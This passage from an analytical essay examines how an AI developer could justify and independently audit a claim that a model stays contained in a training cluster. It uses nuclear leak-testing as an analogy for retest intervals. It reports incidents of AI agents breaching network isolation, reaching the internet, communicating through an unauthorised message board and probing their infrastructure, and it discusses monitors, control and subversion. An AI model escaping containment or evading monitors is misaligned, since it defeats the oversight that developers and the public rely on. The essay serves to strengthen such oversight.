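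Leveson, the engineer who created STPA, makes the more basic objection that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. More documents don't solve this, because the same people select what goes into them. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similar worries. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

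This objection applies to the case for cluster A. The developer chose the target first, found that the sandbox was worse than planned, and then calculated how good the perimeter had to be for the total to be exactly 0.0005. The arithmetic is correct, and the design decision may be right. But a team that starts from the required total will be tempted to stop checking the perimeter once it reaches one in 280.

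### Whether a dissent report is enough

A dissent report responds directly to Leveson because it gives someone the job of proving the case wrong. Its value depends on how likely that person is to find a fatal mistake if there is one. If a dissenter would find 80% of fatal mistakes but finds none, a prior doubt of 5% falls to about 1%. Three such dissenters who all found nothing would lower it to about 0.04% if their oversights were independent, but colleagues who trained the same model and read the same documents are likely to overlook the same things.

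Nobody has published a success rate for dissent reports, but a developer could measure one as it would for a red team. It could insert realistic mistakes, such as a missing connection or a test against the wrong version of M, into copies of old safety cases and count how many the dissenters find. A dissent procedure that has never changed a decision or been tested this way shouldn't reduce anyone's doubt by much.

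Dissent reports don't address the criticism about timing. By the time a dissenter reads the case, the company has built the cluster and scheduled the run, so acting on any serious objection is expensive. The dissenter could have more influence earlier, for example by helping to choose which failures to analyse. Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected a stronger remedy, the "risk case", which is an argument that a system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that its inventors wanted it to replace the safety case, not accompany it.

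The people who hear the dissent may also have reasons to go ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the July breakout, and that the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. Under the September guidelines, a training team would have to answer such a warning formally, and three senior people could each stop the run. That is a real improvement, but all three work for the company and share its deadlines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues for more vetoes, ideally including the board and members of the technical staff, so that people at more than one level of management can stop a run. He also worries about cases that deal with the remaining risks by listing them, and doubts that the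 full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Employees also have to feel safe enough to write an honest report. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the researchers broke rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle this, but even if OpenAI is right, its employees may have become more cautious, and a dissenter who fears the consequences will find fewer than 80% of the mistakes.

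A written record at least makes it harder to ignore an objection quietly. For cluster A, an entry might look like this, with invented figures:

One objection to the safety case is that its list of connections comes from the configuration files that engineers used to build the cluster. If a link is missing from the files, it is also missing from the list, the proofs and the test copies. The dissenter initially put the doubt in the case at 15%, and the training team put it at 5%. In response, technicians traced every cable, found one unlisted maintenance link and removed it. Nobody has yet checked the servers for built-in wireless hardware. After the response, the dissenter's doubt was 8% and the training team's was 3%.

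The response makes the cluster safer, but it also shows that the dissenter was right about the list. The reviewers should therefore use the dissenter's 8%, which puts the worst-case probability of a breach over six months at about 8.5%, so the developer can't honestly claim 0.5%. It can check the servers and reassess the doubt, or publish the higher figure and argue that the run is worth the risk.

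## Having the claim checked by independent parties

Everyone who has judged the case for cluster A so far works for the imaginary developer. The training team put the doubt at 3% and the dissenter put it at 8%. An outsider can't tell whether either figure is an honest estimate, or whether there was a dissenter at all, but an independent assessor could find out. The value of the assessor's opinion depends on who the assessor is, who pays it, what it may see and publish, and what happens when it objects.

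### Three grades of independence

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, requires an independent assessment of safety functions and recognises three grades of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work, but may share an office with the people who do. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources.

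The safety integrity level (SIL) determines the minimum grade for the design of the protective equipment and its software, while the worst consequence of a failure determines it for work on the system as a whole, such as the hazard analysis.

| SIL | Worst consequence | Minimum grade |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
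| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

In the two middle rows, the stricter grade is more appropriate if the engineers have little experience with similar designs, the design is especially complex, or the design or technology is new. All three conditions apply to containment for a frontier model.

For AI, the choice of who checks the claim should depend on the consequence of a failure rather than the SIL. Cluster A's target falls in SIL 3 or SIL 1 depending on the measure, so the checker could be an outside organisation or just a colleague in the same department. The damage M would cause by breaking into a hospital's computers is the same in either case.

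The standard lets a company use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if they are separate enough from the developers in management and resources. This option is a poor fit for AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit teams too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. The dissent reports in OpenAI's guidelines come from another member of the team, so they meet at best the lowest of the standard's three grades of independence.

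### The Nimrod review

A high grade of independence doesn't guarantee a real check. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the government, concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The design had contained this danger for decades, and a careful safety case would have revealed it.

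BAE Systems wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the defence ministry, and QinetiQ, a separate company, acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading the reports but, according to Haddon-Cave, didn't. It never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the meeting where the customer accepted the work. It later signed off the work.

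QinetiQ had the highest grade of independence on the IEC scale, but it had no clearly defined task and nobody made it show what it had checked. The people around it also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. A developer whose models have never escaped could easily make the same assumption about its containment.

Many proposals for AI audits leave the auditor's task just as vague. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews documents on audits of whole AI systems and finds that over half don't specify the auditor's role. This is partly because the field is young, as more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits, because most have neither a clearly independent auditor nor a fixed standard to audit against.

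For cluster A, the contract should therefore list the assessor's tasks, such as tracing the cables, reading the perimeter recorder's logs and repeating some of the red-team campaigns. For each of the seven sub-claims in the safety case, the assessor should state in the report whether they tested the evidence, only read the developer's account of it, or took it on trust without reading that account.

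### Four assessors at OpenAI

Outside testers have traditionally examined a finished AI model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Such tests reveal little about containment, which depends mostly on the systems around the model.

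Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It wants embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with the same access as an employee.

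In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last column of this table shows what their work could contribute to checking a claim like the one about cluster A.

| Assessor | What it examines | Possible use for a containment claim |
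|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Estimating how often models make serious attempts |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases that tests and monitors missed | Estimating attempts and the monitors' detection rate |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the training signal) | Judging whether to trust OpenAI's own measurements of its models |
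| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Finding signs of trouble that monitors could look for |

None of these tasks tests containment itself. None of the four parties is assigned to attack the network perimeter, time Control Room's 35-second stop or try to steal the weights. The closest task is METR's second assessment, which covers OpenAI's monitors. According to Mowshowitz, METR has already run one exercise to stress-test the monitors, and METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a broader one.

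The work could still strengthen what was probably the weakest part of the safety case for cluster A, the estimate of how often M makes serious attempts. Apollo is examining four claims, one of which is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo confirms this claim, that would be some evidence that attempts are rare. METR's search for cases that the monitors missed could also provide an outside estimate of the detection rate, which OpenAI hasn't published.

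But subversion and breaches overlap only partly. Apollo defines subversion as a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The agent that reached an outside chatbot in September crossed a network boundary, which would count as a breach for cluster A whatever the agent was trying to do. So a reviewer could find no subversion even if there had been many breaches.

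Mowshowitz objects more broadly that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this an evaluator's primary function. Outsiders will probably not learn from these assessments whether OpenAI meets its two 30-minute limits for alerts and pauses.

### Who pays

An assessor that depends on the developer for money has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work or continued access. They want auditing firms to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue, and to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. They also say that the lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, and that people who move between auditing and industry, in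 either direction, should have to wait before starting the new job.

Separating auditing from consulting matters because a large consultancy can earn far more by installing a developer's models at other companies than by auditing the developer. Even if the auditing and consulting teams never speak, the consultancy has a reason not to upset the developer.

Standard terms would also stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Several of the authors work for organisations that could sell or supply audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but they also stand to gain if developers adopt the proposal.

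Transluce has chosen to take no money from OpenAI. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays only for computing power and provides devices and a place to work. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. There's no sign that this has influenced its work, which hadn't started when it published the terms.

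Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its system is a different job from telling the public whether the system is good enough, and one organisation should not do both for the same claim.

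Unpaid work is also hard to sustain. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a short audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, one lasting several months costs $1 million or more, and continuous verification costs several million dollars a year. To pay for this without giving the developer control, all developers could contribute to a fund, with someone else choosing the assessor. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't reward a friendly report with another contract.

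### Four levels of audit

How much an assessor can conclude depends on what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The level applies to the audit, not the company, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's containment is very poor. The third column of this table applies the levels to cluster A.

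| Level | Time and access | What the assessor could do for cluster A | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; queries to the model, and a little internal information | Repeat M's break-in exercises and look for gaps in the wording of the claim | Differences between the documents and the real cluster |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of logs, the safety case, interviews with staff | Repeat some of the 60 campaigns, compare the running gateway with the proved one and review exceptions to the firewall rules | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
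| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Follow the perimeter recorder continuously, search for unlisted connections and send in its own red team | Very sophisticated deception, such as a compromised recorder |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several teams, with short-notice inspections and logs that reveal tampering | Install its own recorders, test the hardware and look for clusters the developer hasn't declared | New methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery |

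AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a minimum for frontier AI generally, is too low for a containment claim. An assessor who can only query M could test just one of the seven sub-claims about cluster A, that M's skill stays within the limit. The assessor would have to trust the developer about the connections, the barriers, the separate accounts and everything else.

AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and it is the lowest level that makes sense for containment. At this level the auditor verifies most or all of the safety case and confirms that the system it examined is the one in use. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. In January 2026 the paper's forecast was that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment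 began soon.

An audit of cluster A can be accurate and still mislead people about the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens, which they call abstraction errors:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The assessor examines cluster A while a riskier version of M runs on cluster B.
- **Configuration drift.** An engineer changes a firewall rule the week after the assessor leaves.
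- **Safe parts, unsafe whole.** The sandbox and the gateway each pass their tests, but together they let something through.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The product that customers use is well protected, but the training systems or stored weights are not.

They propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and letting conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For a claim limited to cluster A, an easier step is to print the limits next to the result. The developer could still cite the audit, but not as proof that "our models are contained".

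The levels don't say by how much an audit should reduce doubt. That depends on the share of fatal mistakes the assessor would find. Suppose it would find 70% of them but finds none in the case for cluster A. The dissenter's doubt of 8% then falls to about 2.5%, because

(0.08 × 0.3) / (0.08 × 0.3 + 0.92) ≈ 0.025.

That is a big improvement, but not enough. Even with a containment claim five times as strict, the six-month target allows at most 0.4% doubt. To reduce the doubt from 8% to 0.4%, the assessor would have to find about 95% of fatal mistakes. Nobody has measured what share assessors find in audits of AI containment. A developer could measure it by planting mistakes, as for dissent reports, provided that someone other than the assessor's contacts chose them.

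### What OpenAI lets the assessors see

OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on each assessor's task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model versions from different stages of training, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible. This is much more access than most outside testers have had.

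Apollo Research has the most detailed arrangement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code, data sets and training results, including the models' available reasoning and rewards. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or needs protection as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

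These exceptions are sensible for most subjects, but in an audit of containment, nearly all the important evidence is a security risk in the wrong hands. A developer that applied the exceptions there could honour its agreement in full and still withhold most of what the assessor needs.

To share such material safely, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that only part of the team sees the most sensitive documents. Companies already do this when they examine a rival they may buy. The assessor also needs some secrecy, because a developer that can watch the tests can prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in production use.

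Transluce has six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs, selected internal tests and documents from the safety cases. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has roughly the time of an AAL-1 audit and some of the material of an AAL-2 audit.

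The critics mostly compare these terms with Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly.

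Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of assessment teams, and that it sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the assessors' own announcements confirm much of what it reports. The article also cites METR's October proposal that assessors ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

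OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for key safety claims. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

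Both sides have a point. An assessor with a narrow question doesn't need to read every message in the company, and four months with training data could produce better evidence than a year of unfocused access. But the restriction on conversations is serious. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Someone who knows about an unlisted cable, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sharing information, might keep quiet.

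Staff screening is easier to justify. OpenAI may check Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, as any company would want to before giving external staff access to model weights. But OpenAI could also reject someone because it disliked their earlier reports. If the assessor publishes how many people the company rejected and the general reason for each rejection, outsiders can see whether that is happening.

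### What they may publish

Most of the public will see only the assessor's conclusion, so the rules on publication matter as much as those on access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report.

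Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a containment audit. Containment matters most for those models, since they include new systems still in training, such as the one that reached an outside chatbot in September. An assessor that found a hole in the training cluster might be able to tell OpenAI's board, but not the public.

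Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because staff can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip as fact.

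A containment audit needs a rule that automatically gives the assessor the records it needs to check an employee's statement. Suppose an engineer tells the assessor of cluster A that someone sometimes switches off the perimeter recorder during repairs. If the developer won't confirm this, the assessor has to find the gap in the logs. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it can only report that the developer declined to attest to something, which tells readers very little.

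The developer and the assessor should also agree beforehand on when findings will be published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix flaws before publication. This is reasonable for containment, because a published flaw could be exploited before it is fixed. Security researchers who find flaws in commercial software often give the vendor 90 days to fix them. But the delay needs a fixed end, and the final report should include flaws that the developer has repaired. Otherwise, readers would not know that containment had been breached.

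OpenAI's principles come with four areas it wants assessors to test. A company can reasonably suggest priorities, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. METR has some of this freedom, since it sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within its one training run.

### When the assessor objects

An assessor may object to a refusal of access, to a redaction or to the containment itself. Transluce has a procedure for the first two. It raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. This is better than relying on the managers whose work is under review. But the published terms don't give Transluce the power to stop a training run, and OpenAI makes the final decision on access.

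If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, meaning that it assumes the worst about whatever it couldn't see. Financial auditors follow a similar principle when a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an outside body settle disputes quickly, so that a company can't win by waiting until the audit is over.

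Adverse inference works well for cluster A because the safety case is a list of sub-claims. The developer can refuse to show its firewall rules, but the assessor then marks the sub-claim about the perimeter as unsupported, and the case supports only the sandbox's 14% per attempt.

An objection to the containment itself should have a consequence that both sides agreed on before the audit. The terms for cluster A could read as follows, with invented figures:

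> **Assessor:** An outside body chooses the assessor for two years. The assessor sells nothing else to the developer, and its staff own none of the developer's shares.<br>
> **Payment:** A common fund pays the assessor a fixed yearly fee. The developer can't end the contract early.<br>
> **Access:** The assessor has access to all machines in cluster A, all logs of the perimeter recorder, and any employee willing to talk, without notice to the developer. The most sensitive documents stay on the developer's premises.<br>
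> **Publication:** The conclusion appears within 90 days, in the assessor's words. The developer may remove technical details that would help an attacker, but not results, and the report states how many passages the developer removed.<br>
> **Objection:** If the assessor finds a sub-claim false, M stops running on cluster A within 24 hours. The developer can restart it only after the assessor accepts a repair, or after the board publishes its reasons for overruling the assessor.

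The last line leaves the decision with the developer because a private assessor has no public mandate to forbid anything, but it makes overruling the assessor public and expensive. A developer will rightly object that one overcautious assessor could halt a costly run for weeks, so it would make sense for a second assessor to review any stop that lasts longer than a few days.

### What laws and accords require

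OpenAI agreed to its assessments voluntarily. It presents them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. ITPro quotes the company as saying that in the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". That commitment doesn't specify how well the controls have to work.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased model weights. A developer can comply without commissioning an audit of its containment, as long as it describes what it does. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. Certifiers competing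 for customers could be tempted to be lenient, so the scheme's value would depend on how strictly the state supervised them.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further and calls for developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators to test their most capable models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. But those evaluators test only the model, not the cluster around it, and the code attaches no failure rate to the security goal developers must set.

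None of these texts sets a numerical target for containment, so an assessor working under any of them would have to judge cluster A against a figure the developer chose.

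## Retesting, and reacting when containment fails

An assessor who accepts the claim about cluster A does so only for the cluster and model that existed during the audit, and both will change, perhaps within days. Nuclear plants have a slower version of this problem because the seals and valves of a reactor's containment building wear out. The building is a nearly airtight structure meant to hold back radioactive material after an accident. Since 1973, a US rule known as Appendix J has required plants to test these buildings for leaks before the reactor first starts and for as long as it operates.

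### How a reactor building passes its leak test

NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011) uses two figures that each nuclear plant has to calculate or settle with the regulator. *P*ₐ is the highest pressure the containment building would reach in the design-basis accident, which is the one its designers had to plan for. *L*ₐ is the maximum allowable leakage rate at that pressure, measured as the percentage of the air inside, by weight, that escapes in 24 hours. Plants test the whole building for leaks, as well as each place where something passes through its wall.

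| Test | What it covers | Limit | Original schedule | Longest interval after good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | The whole building | 0.75 *L*ₐ | Three times in ten years | 15 years |
| Type B | Penetrations, such as hatches, seals and cable entries | 0.60 *L*ₐ for Types B and C together | At least every two years; air locks every six months | 10 years; air locks 30 months |
| Type C | Valves that close off pipes through the wall | As above | At least every two years | 75 months |

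The first four columns come from the original rule. In 1995 the NRC added a second option, under which intervals depend on past results, and plants can still choose either one. The longer intervals come from NEI 94-01, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The 2007 version allowed 60 months for valves. The NRC's *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (2023) endorses a later version that allows 75 months.

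Several details of the original rule stop a plant from making its test results look better than they should. Staff inspect the building before a whole-building test and may not repair or adjust anything in between. Valves must close in the normal way, without anyone tightening them first. Staff drain and vent the pipes that would be open in an accident, so that the valves are exposed to the full pressure. A supplementary test then checks the measurement, and the two results must agree to within a quarter of *L*ₐ.

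The guideline also requires two results, one "as found", before any repair, and one "as left", after it. Suppose *L*ₐ is 0.1% a day (an invented figure) and the building leaks 0.09% when staff first test it. The as-found limit is *L*ₐ, so the building passes, and its containment would have been adequate in an accident. But the as-left limit is 0.75 *L*ₐ, so the plant can't restart until repairs bring the leakage down to 0.075%. If the building had leaked 0.2% at first, repairs might still have brought it down to 0.075%. The plant would then have been operating with inadequate containment, possibly for years, and staff would know this only from the as-found figure. If staff repair a leaking valve shortly before the whole-building test, they have to add the leakage they removed to the as-found result.

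Each valve and penetration also has its own administrative limit. Exceeding it counts as a failure even if the valve still works, because the limit is low enough to reveal wear before the valve fails completely.

Under the guideline, a plant tests the whole building at least every 48 months and most penetrations and valves at least every 30 months. It can move to a longer interval after two consecutive passes, usually at least two years apart. A valve loses its longer interval if staff replace it, or modify it so much that its test record no longer applies. If the whole building fails its test, the plant must find the cause, correct it and pass a new test before resuming operation. It must then pass again within 48 months to regain the 15-year interval.

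### Why the intervals could grow

A longer interval between tests gives a leak more time to go unnoticed. If a leak is equally likely to start at any time, it lasts half an interval on average before the next test finds it. Going from three whole-building tests in ten years to one in fifteen raises that average from about 1.7 years to 7.5.

The regulator accepted this because the risk hardly changed. Local tests find almost all leaks, and the few buildings that failed the whole-building test were only slightly over the limit. The NRC calculated that doing one whole-building test every ten years instead of three would increase the risk imperceptibly and save most of the remaining cost. The guideline estimates that the 15-year interval raises the chance of a large early release of radiation at two example plants by less than one in a million per year. Fewer local tests also expose the workers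 who do them to less radiation, and this reduction was at least ten times the possible extra dose to the public.

According to EPRI's *XI.S4 (NUREG-1801 R1)*, leak tests and inspections together have been effective in preventing unacceptable leakage. Visual inspections found a few cases of deterioration that the whole-building test had missed, so a plant that tests every 15 years must also inspect the building during at least three shutdowns between tests.

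### What changes when the threat can grow

Most of the procedure would work for cluster A. The developer can test the whole cluster and each connection through its perimeter, leave the system unchanged before a test, and record results before repairs (the as-found result) and after them. If a developer fixes a firewall rule on Monday and reports a clean red-team exercise on Friday without the as-found result, readers can't tell how long the hole was open.

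A good test record is weaker grounds for longer intervals at cluster A than at a reactor. A reactor building has to withstand the same pressure in every test, because physics and the plant's design determine *P*ₐ. Ten years of good results are therefore evidence of how the building would perform in an accident tomorrow. The equivalent of pressure for cluster A is M's skill, which rises. If it doubled every four months (an assumed rate), M's score would go from 16 hours, including the allowance for missed ability, to the limit of 40 in a little over five months. At that rate, even a long record of clean tests could not justify waiting six months for the next one.

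Tests with a weaker attacker don't solve the problem. The original rule lets plants test at half of *P*ₐ or more, and adjust the limit using the ratio between earlier measurements at low and full pressure. This works if leakage rises predictably with pressure. But a weaker version of M might fail in every campaign while the next version succeeds in the first hour, so the weaker version's results can't be scaled up in the same way. It makes more sense to test with a stronger attacker than expected, for example by giving copies of M expert help and extra computing time, so that the result also covers a somewhat stronger M.

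Attempts on cluster A are also far more frequent than reactor accidents. Suppose someone opens a hole in the firewall at a random moment and M makes 20 serious attempts a year. With a check every six months, the hole stays open for three months on average and M makes about five attempts in that time. With a daily check, it stays open for half a day on average and M makes an expected 0.03 attempts.

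The developer should therefore treat two kinds of test differently. Some tests, such as timing the automatic stop or tracing the cables, check whether a part still works as it did. After good results, the developer can run these tests less often, as with a valve. Other tests attack the containment to see whether it holds against a particular opponent, and their results no longer apply once there is a stronger one.

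### What had been assumed, and who noticed

The breaches that developers disclosed in 2026 show how containment claims can turn out to be false between tests. In July, OpenAI believed its models were in a "highly isolated environment". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later. In September, OpenAI believed its network restrictions kept a model in training off the internet, but its new monitors showed that the restrictions were not doing so.

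Anthropic believed the simulations it used to test its models had no internet access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Anthropic discovered three incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. A scheduled test of the boundary did not find the failure in any of these cases.

The July breach also shows what happens when a developer repairs containment without retesting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Engineers closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuild was completed on 8 July and the models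 reached the internet again the same day. A nuclear plant would have needed a passing as-left test before it restarted. A red team might well have found a way out within a day, as the models did.

Blasting News also names Meta among the developers whose models reached outside systems. When several companies have similar failures, an assessor should look for a common cause. One obvious candidate is an outside testing firm that works for more than one of them. A single mistake in that firm's network could defeat containment for all its clients, while each client saw only what looked like an isolated accident. Such a firm can't explain OpenAI's two breaches, because the company says both occurred in its own research systems. Every developer that reports a breach should name the outside testing firm, if any, whose systems were involved, so that assessors can check for this cause in other cases.

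Nuclear operators already pool this kind of information. The industry surveyed its plants in 2001 and gathered more results in 2007 before it proposed 15-year intervals between tests. Under the guideline, plants should also review their test programmes in light of experience elsewhere. Anthropic's review shows that sharing information this way works for AI too, though the review began only after another company's models had broken into a third company.

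### Triggers and operating limits for cluster A

A trigger is a change that requires the developer to retest before M can use tools again, regardless of when the next scheduled test is due. The next table lists six proposed triggers for cluster A.

| Trigger | What may no longer be true | What to do before M uses tools again |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of M, or a break-in score 25% above that of the last attacker | M's skill is within the limit; the earlier attacks were strong enough | Repeat the campaigns with the new version |
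| A new tool, longer runs, or more copies working together | The list of connections is complete; the claim describes the real threat | Trace what M can now reach, then attack from there |
| A change to the gateway, firewall, virtual machines or administrator accounts | The perimeter lets M through at most once in 280 tries; no single fault opens both barriers | Test the changed part before and after the change, and repeat the gateway proof |
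| New kinds of task, or weaker safeguards on M's behaviour | M makes at most ten serious attempts in six months | Run a small, closely watched batch and count the attempts |
| A newly disclosed flaw in software the cluster uses, or a breach at another developer or a supplier | The barriers don't share that weakness | Search the cluster and its old logs for the same fault |
| A breach, an escape from the sandbox, or a planted breach that nobody detects | The part of the safety case that covers it | Find the cause, repair it and repeat the failed test |

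The first trigger needs care because M changes throughout training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July breach, and found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them both became more common as the run went on. A test at the start of such a run therefore gives little evidence of how the model will behave at the end. For cluster A, the developer could measure M's skill every week and repeat the campaigns whenever the score has risen by a quarter. Running the 60 campaigns of 48 hours in parallel, on 60 copies of the cluster, would take two days.

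OpenAI's findings also show why tasks belong on the list. The test behind the July breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A developer that adds very hard or impossible tasks may therefore increase the number of attempts without changing the model or the cluster.

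Safeguards can make an even larger difference. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. Suppose the developer had estimated that M would make ten attempts with similar safeguards on, then switched them off to measure M's full hacking ability. If M then made 1,000 attempts, and containment still had a 0.0005 probability of failing on each one, the chance of a breach would rise from 0.5% to about 39%.

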